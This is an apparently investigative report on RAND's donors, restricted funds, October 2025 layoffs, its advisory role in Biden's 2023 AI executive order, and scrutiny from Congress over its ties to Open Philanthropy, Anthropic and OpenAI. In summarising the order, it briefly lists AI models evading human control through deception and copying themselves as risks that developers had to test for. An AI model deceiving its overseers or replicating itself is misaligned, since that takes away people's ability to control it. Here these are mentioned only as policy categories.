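Open Philanthropy's listed gifts are too small for it to be the unnamed donor. They total $56 million, including those for biosecurity, and Good Ventures had already paid at least $38 million that could count toward them. That leaves at most about $18 million unpaid, roughly half of what the unnamed donor owed.

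Most of the pledge must also have been new. RAND collected $18.1 million of its older pledges during fiscal 2025, so at most $10 million of them could have been outstanding at the end of the year. The unnamed donor must have pledged at least $25 million that year, twice the total of Open Philanthropy's listed AI gifts. RAND's entire share of The Audacious Project's money would not have been enough either, and the High Tide payment suggests that the group's members pay RAND separately. Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures could have made a large gift that neither has listed, but it is at least as plausible that the donor has no interest in AI.

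RAND had many other donors. In November 2024, early in fiscal 2025, it announced that its Tomorrow Demands Today campaign had raised $466 million since March 2020, more than any earlier RAND campaign (RAND, 2024). It thanked the Epstein Family Foundation for an institute on veterans, and the Lowy Family Foundation for centers on the middle class and on housing and homelessness. It also named Marcia Carlucci, Arnold Ventures, the Gates Foundation, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Wallace Foundation. It did not single out Open Philanthropy, although Open Philanthropy had by then committed $43.5 million to RAND for AI and biosecurity.

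The campaign total included grants as well as gifts, which helps explain why it is so much larger than the contributions in the accounts. At the end of September 2025, supporters had also named RAND in wills, retirement accounts or insurance policies for a total of $25.9 million, which did not yet count as income.

RAND published its tax return for fiscal 2025 in July 2026 (RAND 2026). US law lets a public charity withhold contributors' names from the public copy of its return, so the return does not reliably show who gave what. Researchers can search donors' returns instead. Private foundations must list their grants, but individuals need not, and a gift made through a donor-advised fund appears under the fund's sponsor rather than the person who directed it.

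The compilations that draw on these returns also have large gaps. Grantable attributes 79% of RAND's recorded grants from 2020 to 2024 to Good Ventures. This figure is misleading as a measure of RAND's private funding because Grantable's list of the 25 largest funders omits the Gates Foundation and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, both of which RAND thanked for notable support. The list includes $1 million from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs commit money to good causes. The stated purpose is only "fund charitable activities", so it is unclear whether the payment was related to AI.

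The source of most of the fiscal 2025 increase is therefore unknown outside RAND, though the department that booked the pledges could quickly identify it.

### Restricted money and the restatement

RAND's accounts give some idea of what the new money was for, because they list restricted net assets, the balances RAND may use only as donors specify, by purpose. The balance for Global and Emerging Risks, the division that contains the AI center, rose from $8.6 million to $18.6 million during fiscal 2025. The increase is consistent with the Canary award, though not all of the division's work is on AI. The balance for national security research and training rose by $7.8 million.

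The largest increase, from $18.4 million to $42.2 million, was in general support. Donors had not tied this money to a research field, so RAND could spend it on AI, education or building upkeep, although donors may have limited when it could be used. These balances count only unspent money, so they exclude gifts that RAND received and spent within the year. Still, they do not support the idea that the unexplained $63 million was mostly for AI.

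"Discretionary" and "unrestricted" have different meanings at RAND. Open Philanthropy's listed AI gifts in fiscal 2024 were all discretionary and totaled $24 million, but RAND recorded only $3.8 million of contributions without donor restrictions that year. It must have treated most of the money as restricted in some way, or entered it elsewhere. Perhaps Matheny could choose the projects but had to stay within emerging technology or another stated field. A restriction on timing alone would have produced the same entry, so the accounts don't show how much freedom he had.

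RAND also misclassified some donors' money, which is another reason for caution. During fiscal 2025 its managers found that they had left some funds in the restricted category after the time limits expired, and had recorded other gifts as restricted to a purpose when they were not. RAND restated its 2024 accounts, moving $9.3 million from restricted to unrestricted net assets and leaving the total unchanged. A separate error concerned conditional contract and grant revenue in earlier years.

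In the report to the government, RAND's auditors called the problem a material weakness, meaning there was a reasonable possibility that RAND's controls would miss a serious misstatement. RAND moved money between the categories manually, and its managers had not adequately checked whether donor agreements contained conditions or gave management full discretion over the spending. The auditors recommended a documented review of each agreement when RAND records a gift. RAND agreed with the finding. Its published plan describes a checklist for moving money out of the restricted category once a donor pays, which addresses the late releases more directly than the misread agreements.

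The auditors did not name the gifts involved. Nothing suggests that anyone misused donors' money, and the auditors judged that the corrected accounts presented RAND's finances fairly. But RAND's accountants had misjudged whether some donors' gifts left management full discretion, and that is also an important question about Open Philanthropy's gifts. Contributions recorded without donor restrictions rose from $3.8 million to $24.7 million in fiscal 2025. Closer reading of the agreements may explain part of the rise, or RAND may have received more unrestricted gifts.

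According to the previous year's audit, RAND's fundraising staff learned that the balance due on a large pledge had fallen and reported this to the accountants as a revenue adjustment instead of a write-off. RAND has since corrected the accounting. An unconditional pledge binds the donor on paper, but this case shows that RAND can receive less than it recorded, and a nonprofit that hopes for more gifts has little reason to sue a donor.

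### The October 2025 layoffs

RAND laid off 192 people three weeks after the end of its best recorded year for gifts. Seventy-three of them worked at its Santa Monica headquarters, which had about 800 employees, according to *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (Casuso, 2025). The local cuts covered 43 job titles and included seven policy analysts, five policy researchers, five behavioral or social scientists and three engineers.

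RAND said it cut more than 11% of its global workforce, according to a Los Angeles Daily News story excerpted in Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*. The newspaper calculated that more than 260 people might have lost their jobs, based on the 2,396 employees counted in a 2023 tax filing. The later figure of 192 implies a workforce of about 1,700. The two headcounts are probably compatible, since tax returns count everyone employed at any point in the year.

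The spokesman, Jeremy Rawitch, confirmed the layoffs without giving the newspaper a reason. In a statement, he called the decision "difficult but necessary" and described it as a return to "staffing levels of a few years ago". In its filing with the state, RAND cited a lack of work for at least one layoff and described the cuts as an adjustment to unspecified changes in the broader research environment.

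Judging by RAND's accounts, a likely cause is that its spending grew beyond what its contracts could support. In fiscal 2025, income from contracts fell by about $18 million, or 5%, while spending on research rose by $69 million. Personnel costs grew by 13%. Excluding money that donors had restricted, RAND spent $13.3 million more than it took in, after a surplus of $26.8 million the year before.

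This also explains how record gifts and layoffs could come so close together. Much of the new money was promised for later, and donors had restricted $71.9 million of the $96.7 million when they gave it. Money for Canary could not pay an education researcher whose contract had ended. RAND did have $376 million available to spend within a year, including investments its board had set aside, enough for a little over eight months of expenses. Its reserves had covered about as many months in 2022, and Frank Stanton had wanted a full year's worth in the 1960s. The board evidently preferred cutting staff to drawing the reserves down further.

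It is not publicly known whether the layoffs spared the AI center. The job titles in the state filing do not show which divisions people worked in, and RAND published no breakdown. The center had been formed by a merger only three weeks earlier, and a merger can eliminate jobs even in a well-funded field. But it had also just gained a three-year commitment for one of its main projects. If the center did lose fewer people than the rest of RAND, that could have happened without any donor asking for it. Teams with restricted gifts can keep paying their staff when contract income falls, so layoffs elsewhere can shift the balance of research toward the donors' subjects.

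## The 2023 executive order and the objections of RAND staff

In the fall of 2023, RAND researchers helped the White House with an executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy had made its first AI gift to RAND that April, and it made a second, nearly twice as large, in October, the month President Biden signed the order. At an internal meeting, some RAND employees objected to the direction of RAND's AI work. Politico obtained a recording of the meeting and reported in December on the objections and RAND's part in the order. Much of the later criticism of RAND's AI funding goes back to that article.

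### Alstott's testimony

On September 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott testified before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. He had come to RAND from the Biden White House, where he worked on technology and national security. Earlier he had managed research programs at IARPA, the intelligence agency that Matheny once directed. While at RAND, he was also advising a federal agency, the National Science Foundation, as an expert.

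His audience was receptive. The chair, Maggie Hassan, and the senior Republican, Mitt Romney, both said at the outset that AI's dangers concerned them more than its benefits (transcript, Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

The written version, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), made six recommendations. Three covered the development of large AI models, from the chips to the release, one covered sharing information about safety problems, and two covered companies that make DNA to order. The most ambitious called for an independent assessment of the largest models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Developers might have to hold back a model that failed. Alstott told Hassan that the government could give such a model "a green light or a red light".

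He wrote that existing models could already help people outside governments carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. The only source he cited in the document was earlier testimony by Matheny. He was more guarded when Hassan asked about the danger, saying that RAND was still running an experiment that compared teams with and without AI, and was still identifying "what the size of that risk is today". The two statements are compatible, since a model might help an attacker a little or a great deal, but a senator who read only the written one could have thought the question more settled than it was.

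Another witness, Dewey Murdick, disagreed with Alstott, although the two had a donor and a former boss in common. Murdick ran CSET, the Georgetown center that Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. Alstott considered information one of the last barriers to making dangerous pathogens. Murdick said that this barrier was already extremely low, so other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority than addressing chatbots.

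Alstott's testimony included a note that the opinions were his alone and that the testimony was "not a research publication". The quality review that RAND requires for its publications therefore did not necessarily apply, although he introduced himself as a RAND scientist when he gave senators his recommendations.

### The order of October 30

About five weeks later, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had contributed to new export controls and to "a key executive action" expected from the White House the following week. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes the remark. On October 30, Biden signed Executive Order 14110.

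The executive order directed more than 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions, according to Harris and Jaikaran (2024) in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*. The actions covered subjects ranging from visas for AI researchers to civil rights. Politico connected RAND with Section 4, on safety and security, which contained the main requirements for AI developers.

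The full text of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied those demands to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

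The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Anyone developing such a model, or showing an intent to, had to tell the government about:

- its training plans and the physical and digital security around the training
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected them
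- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done about any problems

The government was to write guidelines for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the manipulation of events, or a model's ability to copy itself.

The order set reporting thresholds based on computing power, which applied until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The threshold for a model was 10²⁶ operations in training, where an operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences it was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because such models can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Owners also had to report any computing cluster in a single data center that had very fast internal connections and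 could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

According to Alstott, 10²⁶ operations was several times what anyone had yet used to train a model. The general threshold therefore applied to companies' plans for the next generation of models and probably not to any existing model.

Section 4 also required the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. It set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, and made federal research funding depend on buying from suppliers that followed it. Nothing in the section let the government stop a company from training or releasing a model. Under the closest provision, the Secretary of Homeland Security was to recommend ways to regulate models that might help someone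 make weapons of mass destruction.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden issued it (note in the U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Within days he signed another order telling his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's (Federal Register, 2025). Two RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn Biden's order, and had suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Senator Ted Cruz quoted their warning in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

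### How much of the testimony the order contains

The order took up five of Alstott's six recommendations in part and none in full.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | In the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners report clusters of, for example, more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, keep them secure, and check the identity of customers running very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. No security standard for clusters. Planned identity checks and reports cover foreign cloud customers only | In part |
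| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations follow security procedures during and after training | Developers report what security they have. No minimum standard | In part |
| Independent assessment of those models before and during training and before release, with unsafe ones held back | Developers report their own test results, and the government writes testing guidelines. No independent assessment or power to hold a model back | In part |
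| A "safe harbor" in which companies and government can share safety and security problems | Nothing | Not at all |
| Companies selling gene synthesis services or machines check who their customers are | Customer screening as part of a framework that suppliers are encouraged to follow. No specific rule for machines | In part |
| Mandatory screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs, for its potential to cause disease | Screening standards with no set length, binding on federally funded buyers but not on others | In part |

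Cruz's letter claimed that the order "captures all six" recommendations, but the order did not include the safe harbor and adopted independent assessment only in part. It kept the testing but dropped the independent assessor and the power to refuse approval. The order was also more lenient on cluster size than Alstott's recommendation. The best AI chips of 2023 performed roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster of 10,000 would have fallen well short of the order's threshold.

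Much of what the White House left out probably required legislation. A president cannot protect companies from private lawsuits by executive order, and would have struggled to create a licensing system for AI models without a new law. Alstott was addressing senators, who could legislate on both, so the omissions don't show that the White House disagreed with him.

The overlap also does not show that Alstott wrote any of the order. The signing came only 41 days after his testimony, and the White House must have begun work on a text this long much earlier. If he was already advising officials by September, his testimony may have echoed their drafts.

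The order also built on existing policy. Its provisions on foreign cloud customers extended an order from January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, and it told officials to draw on existing government guidance for DNA screening. Similar ideas were common in Washington. Before any witness spoke on September 19, Romney listed proposals he had already heard, including expert testing of new models before release and tracking powerful chips. Matheny and Alstott may also have brought some of these ideas from the White House, in which case RAND would have been proposing them to people who had helped develop them.

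The most specific match between Alstott's testimony and the order is the figure of 10²⁶ for the largest models. This could be a sign of common drafting, but 10²⁶ is also the obvious choice for anyone who wanted a round number just above the largest existing model. If that model was only several times smaller, as Alstott indicated, 10²⁵ would probably have covered systems already in use. The order's separate threshold for biological models does not appear in his testimony.

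### What RAND contributed

RAND has acknowledged helping with the order, so the dispute is over how much it contributed. According to Cruz's letter, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND personnel gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4. Cruz also wrote that a RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

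These descriptions may refer to the same documents, because experts who advise officials writing a rule often do so by suggesting wording. It matters more whether RAND suggested a sentence on DNA screening or supplied most of a section. Settling that would require the drafts, and no draft from RAND is known to be public.

RAND's spokesman at the time, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND exists to research critical topics and share "that research, analysis and expertise with policymakers", according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" because policymakers asked for it (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI*, 2025). This fits with what Matheny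 told the meeting, where he credited RAND's analyses and claimed no part for himself. Cruz treated Matheny's remark as an open admission that RAND had helped draft the order, which goes further than the words Matheny is known to have used.

Some later reports exaggerated RAND's role. DailyAI, a small trade site, wrote that RAND's work included "drafting the final documents". The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (2024) originally stated that RAND drafted the order, but an editor's correction changed this to say that RAND helped consult on it and guide it. Neither article adds its own evidence about the drafting, so they do not corroborate Politico.

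### The staff objections

Most of what is known about the objections comes from Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who obtained the recording. Two days after the article appeared, his colleague Ben Schreckinger interviewed him for a Politico newsletter, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023). Schreckinger wrote in the introduction that some employees worried that RAND, having taken Open Philanthropy's money, had become a vehicle for putting effective altruism's ideas into policy.

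This is a journalist's summary and could cover more than one complaint. Some employees might have thought RAND was spending too much effort on hypothetical catastrophes and too little on present harms such as biased software. Others might have accepted the subject but disliked seeing RAND's name behind a movement's political program. Schreckinger's wording suggests that employees were objecting at least partly to this kind of advocacy.

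In the interview, Bordelon mostly gave his own assessment of AI policy in Washington. He understood that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions "beyond 'Here's the area we'd like you to focus on.'" The October gift, which Open Philanthropy left Matheny to divide among projects, fits that description. Bordelon also thought the money had a chilling effect, because people at think tanks who doubted the focus on extinction were reluctant to say so on the record. He may well be right, but the claim is hard to test, because he takes the absence of named critics as evidence that critics are afraid.

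The Washington Examiner quotes Matheny on the coming executive action but not on the complaints, and Schreckinger does not quote his answers either. RAND's public statements address the complaints only in part. In 2023 RAND maintained that Open Philanthropy's funding did not influence the substance of its policy recommendations. This responds to the charge that funding influenced RAND's conclusions, but not to an employee who objects to the choice of subject or to RAND's closeness to the people writing the order. In 2025 a spokesperson told Fox News that AI as an "existential threat" was "not the lens" through which RAND approached the technology, and that Matheny considered a wide range of views essential.

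This is thin evidence about RAND's staff as a whole. It rests on one outlet's account of one recording, the employees are unnamed, and nobody counted how many of RAND's nearly 2,000 employees agreed with them. The objectors could have been a handful or spoken for hundreds, so a single recording cannot support Schreckinger's phrase "a wave of internal concern." The Daily Beast repeated the accusation three months later without any new witness. RAND has not disputed in its known replies that staff objected, so there is little reason to doubt that some were unhappy.

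No present or former RAND employee is known to have repeated the complaint under their own name. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, came closest. In December 2023 he argued in Barron's that philosophical debates such as the one over effective altruism were a distraction for AI policy. The following month he told VentureBeat (*AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*) that neither effective altruism nor the opposing movement, which wants faster AI development, was "particularly helpful", because both rested on the assumptions of a small group. But he denied that anyone could steer RAND. "I invite anyone to try to push an ideological agenda," he said, "because it is not set up to do that."

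Posard's example shows that a RAND researcher could publicly criticize the movement's ideas within weeks of the Politico article. His account is weaker evidence on whether the money had influence, because he was defending his employer to a reporter and, as a sociologist who studies the military, would not necessarily have seen how the AI researchers worked with the White House.

In March 2024 RAND publicized a panel at which five of its experts differed on the risks of AI. A RAND newsletter reported that Benjamin Boudreaux feared "a set of incremental harms that worsen over time" and that Jonathan Welburn was concerned about inequality. Alstott again emphasized that AI could supply the knowledge needed to make biological and other weapons. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity’s Greatest Challenge Yet* reported that Nidhi Kalra was less concerned about AI itself than about the problems it might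 worsen, such as climate change and nuclear war. The disagreement shows that RAND had not imposed a single view on these researchers. But RAND arranged the event itself after months of criticism, and researchers who disagree about AI in public may still not feel free to discuss who pays for their work.

### Technical help or an "epic infiltration"

Defenders of RAND's role in the order can argue that RAND exists to advise the government. Federal agencies have sought its advice since 1946, and according to RAND, officials also asked for its help with the order. They had good reason to want help. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official who testified beside Alstott, told the senators that when the two of them left government there had been "a dramatic shortage of AI talent". Officials who were short of experts would naturally call a former colleague who knew both the subject and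 how the White House works. Even Bordelon did not think it especially unusual for Matheny and Alstott to go from the White House to a think tank that advises it. He was bothered by their connection to a well-funded ideological movement.

Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, rejected the idea that effective altruists had duped anyone. He told VentureBeat that many officials had been working on AI long before effective altruists arrived in Washington. Beall runs a company that sells AI testing and training to governments, so he has an interest in officials taking the risks seriously, but he said the company had accepted no philanthropic money.

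According to VentureBeat, an unnamed biosecurity researcher in Washington told Politico that a network of funders linked to effective altruism amounted to "an epic infiltration" of policy circles. The researcher did not, in that phrase, accuse RAND of anything in particular. An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny had deliberately placed people who shared his fears about AI in government and among its contractors.

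A speech Matheny gave at an effective altruism forum in 2017, while he was at IARPA, provides some support for this. He called government jobs "low-hanging fruit" that "we should be picking as effective altruists". He said that even fairly junior positions could carry great influence, and that people could also influence government from outside, as contractors or at think tanks. RAND's spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny was interested in encouraging talented young people to enter public service. The speech is consistent with that explanation too, since many movements and professions encourage their members to work in government. But he was plainly recommending public service as a way to advance a particular set of priorities, and six years later he was running a think tank whose researchers were advising the White House on one of them.

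VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* also found that Matheny and Alstott had strong ties to the effective altruism community. Until the end of 2023, Matheny sat on a trust that could choose some of the directors of Anthropic, an AI company whose future models were likely to come under the order. Anthropic described the trust's members as financially disinterested, so he did not stand to profit, but the role was still awkward for the head of an institute advising on rules for the company.

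Any plan to write the movement's program into federal policy only partly succeeded. Officials kept the reporting duties but left out the independent assessments Alstott had asked for, which would have done the most to slow down a dangerous model. This suggests that the White House treated RAND like any other adviser, taking what it wanted and what the law allowed. Alstott had worked for the same offices about a year earlier, and they would probably have consulted him even if Open Philanthropy had given RAND nothing.

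The gifts may have mattered simply by paying for the time RAND spent on the advice. In its statement to Fox News, RAND mentioned requests from policymakers but not a contract, which is how agencies usually buy its advice. If there was no contract, RAND paid for the work from its own funds or from gifts. A donor with strong views about AI may therefore have subsidized advice to the White House without knowing what the advice would be.

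## Scrutiny from Congress and the press, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee complained about a planned federal research partnership that reportedly included RAND. Senator Ted Cruz wrote a letter in September 2024 accusing RAND of serving both the Biden administration and the AI industry. Some of his claims were accurate, but others were outdated or wrong. He also overlooked one of the closest links between RAND's donor and an AI company. After Trump returned to office, conservative news outlets and administration officials took up the criticism. By the fall of 2026, their main target was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

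### The House letter to NIST

The White House had assigned NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to set up an AI Safety Institute, but NIST was short of money and likely to need outside researchers. On November 2, 2023, three days after Biden signed the executive order, NIST staff told the House Science Committee that the agency planned to give research grants to two outside groups, according to Heather Vaughan, a spokeswoman for the committee's chairman. There was no apparent competition or public notice. Vaughan said lawmakers grew more concerned when NIST left the plan out of a public listening session on November 17 and a briefing for congressional staff on December 11.

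Three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, on December 14, 2023. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023) lists the signers as the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the leaders of two subcommittees. They wrote that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". They expected NIST to hold anyone it funded to the scientific standards of other federal research. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) also reported their concern that NIST might fund organizations that did not have to be open about their research.

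The lawmakers did not identify the two groups. They mentioned RAND only in a footnote, which cited its recent report on AI and biological threats as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. The news story *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* named RAND as one of NIST's intended partners, based on two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major tech company. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny it, and RAND did not respond to questions. The footnote lends the story some support, since the lawmakers could have criticized many other reports. But one of the two sources worked in an industry that the new institute might test, and so had an interest in who did the testing.

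Both sources said that RAND's connection with Open Philanthropy worried the committee. But the letter, as the press reported it, concerned methods and procurement, and its objections would have applied equally to a RAND study paid for by the Pentagon. RAND was used to receiving federal work without competition, but its government-sponsored centers do so under published rules, and NIST did not seem to be following any. The complaint about peer review was accurate but incomplete. RAND reviews its own publications, and although this process can be rigorous, RAND chooses the reviewers. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of the tech nonprofit Humane Intelligence, saw a larger issue and thought Congress was beginning to notice ideological and political perspectives "wrapped up in scientific language".

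NIST said that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions. On December 19 it asked outside experts and companies for advice on how to evaluate AI models, according to a news report carried by AIPressRoom. The request may have been unrelated to the letter. There is no public sign that NIST later gave RAND a grant under the original plan.

### Senator Cruz's letter

Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on September 13, 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election. In the letter, which the committee published, he described the executive order as a plan to control what Americans could see and share, and called Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, Biden's "AI Czar". He wrote that RAND had a part in the order because it had close ties to AI companies that benefited from it and had already helped the administration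 censor social media.

Cruz based the censorship charge largely on government contracts. The Department of Homeland Security hired RAND in September 2021 to study which of its missions were vulnerable to false information. In June 2022 it hired RAND again, without competition, to develop a research agenda on countering it. Cruz also cited a 2023 RAND report on virtual worlds and an April 2024 paper in which two RAND researchers discussed requirements for content moderation on AI platforms. This evidence shows that RAND studied misinformation and sometimes favored regulating it, but Cruz gave no example of RAND asking a company to remove a post. The reporting duties in the order mainly concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and the part of section 4 closest to his complaint dealt with detecting and labeling AI-generated content.

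If Cruz was right about censorship, RAND's ordinary government clients had compromised its independence, and Open Philanthropy had little to do with that. His claims about the AI industry are more relevant to Open Philanthropy's gifts.

He wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023, which matches the gifts of that April and October. By the time he wrote, Open Philanthropy had also made three more AI gifts, worth $13.5 million, and the biosecurity gift of $14 million.

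Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. This is wrong, because neither company owned it and most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, an article in Fortune (Roytburg, 2025), reports that Open Philanthropy had itself funded research on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) at both companies. A more accurate claim would have been that Open Philanthropy's main donor was an investor in Anthropic.

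He gave RAND two weeks to answer five requests, which the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) summarizes. He wanted:

- an account of RAND's role in drafting the order
- the names of people at RAND who had worked on the order, who had joined from the federal government since October 2023, or who had received pay from another organization for their work at RAND
- a list of RAND's federal grants and contracts since January 2021 on AI or misinformation
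- a list of meetings with federal employees between June 1 and November 1, 2023
- all the documents and research RAND had given the federal government since January 2021

The last request, at least as the Benton Institute words it, would have covered nearly everything that RAND's four federal centers produced in almost four years, much of it classified. It would also have covered any draft of the executive order, which could have shown how much of section 4 RAND wrote. But Cruz did not ask for the gift agreements or for RAND's correspondence with Open Philanthropy, so he would have learned much more about RAND's dealings with the White House than about its relationship with its donor, even from a complete answer.

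RAND is not known to have published a reply, though it may have answered privately. Cruz could not force it to reply, because the minority party's senior member cannot issue subpoenas on his own. He became chairman in January 2025, the month Trump revoked the order, and then pursued similar complaints against others. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he investigated whether the Future of Privacy Forum had used federal grants to promote state AI laws. The committee says he also released a report accusing a federal cybersecurity agency of pressing social media companies to police lawful speech. He may have seen little to gain from pursuing RAND once the order was gone.

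### Matheny, Muehlhauser and Anthropic

Cruz wrote that Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, citing an Anthropic announcement from September 2023. That was true at the time of the announcement, but Matheny left the trust in December 2023, nine months before Cruz's letter. In a notice quoted in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Anthropic said he left to preempt any conflicts with RAND's "policy-related initiatives".

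According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust gives a group of outsiders the power, over time, to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. They were Anthropic's outside counsel for the arrangement, so they know how it works but are hardly neutral about its merits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as insulated from any financial interest in the company. But people who help run an institution usually want it to succeed, and Matheny might also have come to see AI policy as Anthropic's executives did, without anyone intending this.

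Matheny's resignation removed the conflict for RAND's later work, but he was still a trustee while RAND was advising the White House on the order, and left only after Biden signed it. Politico published its article on RAND's role in the month he left, though it is not clear which came first. RAND has said that Matheny had no role in crafting the order, but its statement does not cover whether he discussed the subject with the colleagues who did help, or whether he stepped back from any of the trust's business in those months.

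Cruz missed a connection that may be more awkward. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended half of Open Philanthropy's AI money for RAND, also sat on Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced in *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* that Muehlhauser was leaving to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. He left in 2024, so he was probably still a director when he recommended both of the 2023 gifts. If so, an Anthropic director recommended $10.5 million in October 2023 for an Anthropic trustee to allocate at RAND. That same month, the White House issued an order affecting Anthropic with RAND's help.

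Open Philanthropy very likely would have supported Matheny whoever sat on Anthropic's board. It had backed his center at Georgetown in 2019, before Anthropic existed, and it cited his record there again when it explained its 2024 gift to RAND. The gifts went to RAND, not to Matheny, and nothing suggests that Anthropic asked for them. Still, a more cautious grantmaker would have had someone who was not on Anthropic's board make the recommendation. Muehlhauser's departure from the board ended the overlap, but he recommended RAND's next gift, in April 2024, at about the time he left.

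Cruz feared that AI companies had gained influence over a think tank. Critics on the left have since raised the reverse concern, that the national security establishment has gained influence over an AI company. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) points out that the head of a leading national security think tank is now one of the trust's four members. A shared trustee could carry influence either way, which is a good reason to avoid one.

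### Tasha McCauley and OpenAI

Cruz's evidence of a tie between RAND and OpenAI was that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND, had sat on OpenAI's board. He wrote that she had "just left" the board the previous November, ten months before his letter. She was on the board throughout the months when RAND was advising on the order. A researcher in that position could have passed on confidential information or tilted RAND's advice toward rules that suited OpenAI.

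McCauley is a poor example of the industry's influence, however. She left OpenAI's board after she and other directors tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. One of Cruz's footnotes cites a news report about former directors warning that the company could not be trusted to govern itself. No public evidence connects her with RAND's work on the order. Her departure ended the potential conflict of interest, but it resulted from a dispute inside OpenAI and does not show how well RAND's conflict rules worked.

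### The Horizon Institute

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that trains people with technical skills and places them as fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. Cruz wrote that Matheny sat on Horizon's board. About a year later, the Examiner described him as a former member of its advisory board. Such boards usually have no power over money or staff, so Cruz probably overstated the role. When and why Matheny left is unclear.

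RAND has also taken on Horizon fellows. Horizon, which has the same main donor as RAND's AI center, therefore helps choose some of the people who work at RAND. If Horizon pays a fellow's salary there, the donor also supports RAND's research with money that does not appear among its gifts to RAND. Cruz's request for the names of people who had received outside pay might have revealed such support.

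A larger concern is that one donor can fund several people who meet through their work. A Senate aide on a Horizon fellowship might read a RAND study funded by Open Philanthropy, then check it with an expert at Matheny's old center at Georgetown. The aide, RAND and the expert would seem independent of one another. All three might be honest and even correct, but their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked.

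Cruz extended this argument beyond RAND. In 2024 he sent federal agencies several letters about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets nonprofits and universities lend staff to the government. He argued that the fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their funders. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", which he called a conflict of interest. His comment blurs the distinction between the AI industry and the philanthropists who provide most of Horizon's known funding, one of whom had invested in an AI company.

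Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that the host office directs each fellow's work and that it does not screen applicants for ideology. Its placements partly support this. Nine fellows had gone to Republican offices in Congress and six to Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited fellows. Some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. But even without screening, a program can attract mostly people worried about AI because they are the ones who apply.

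### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

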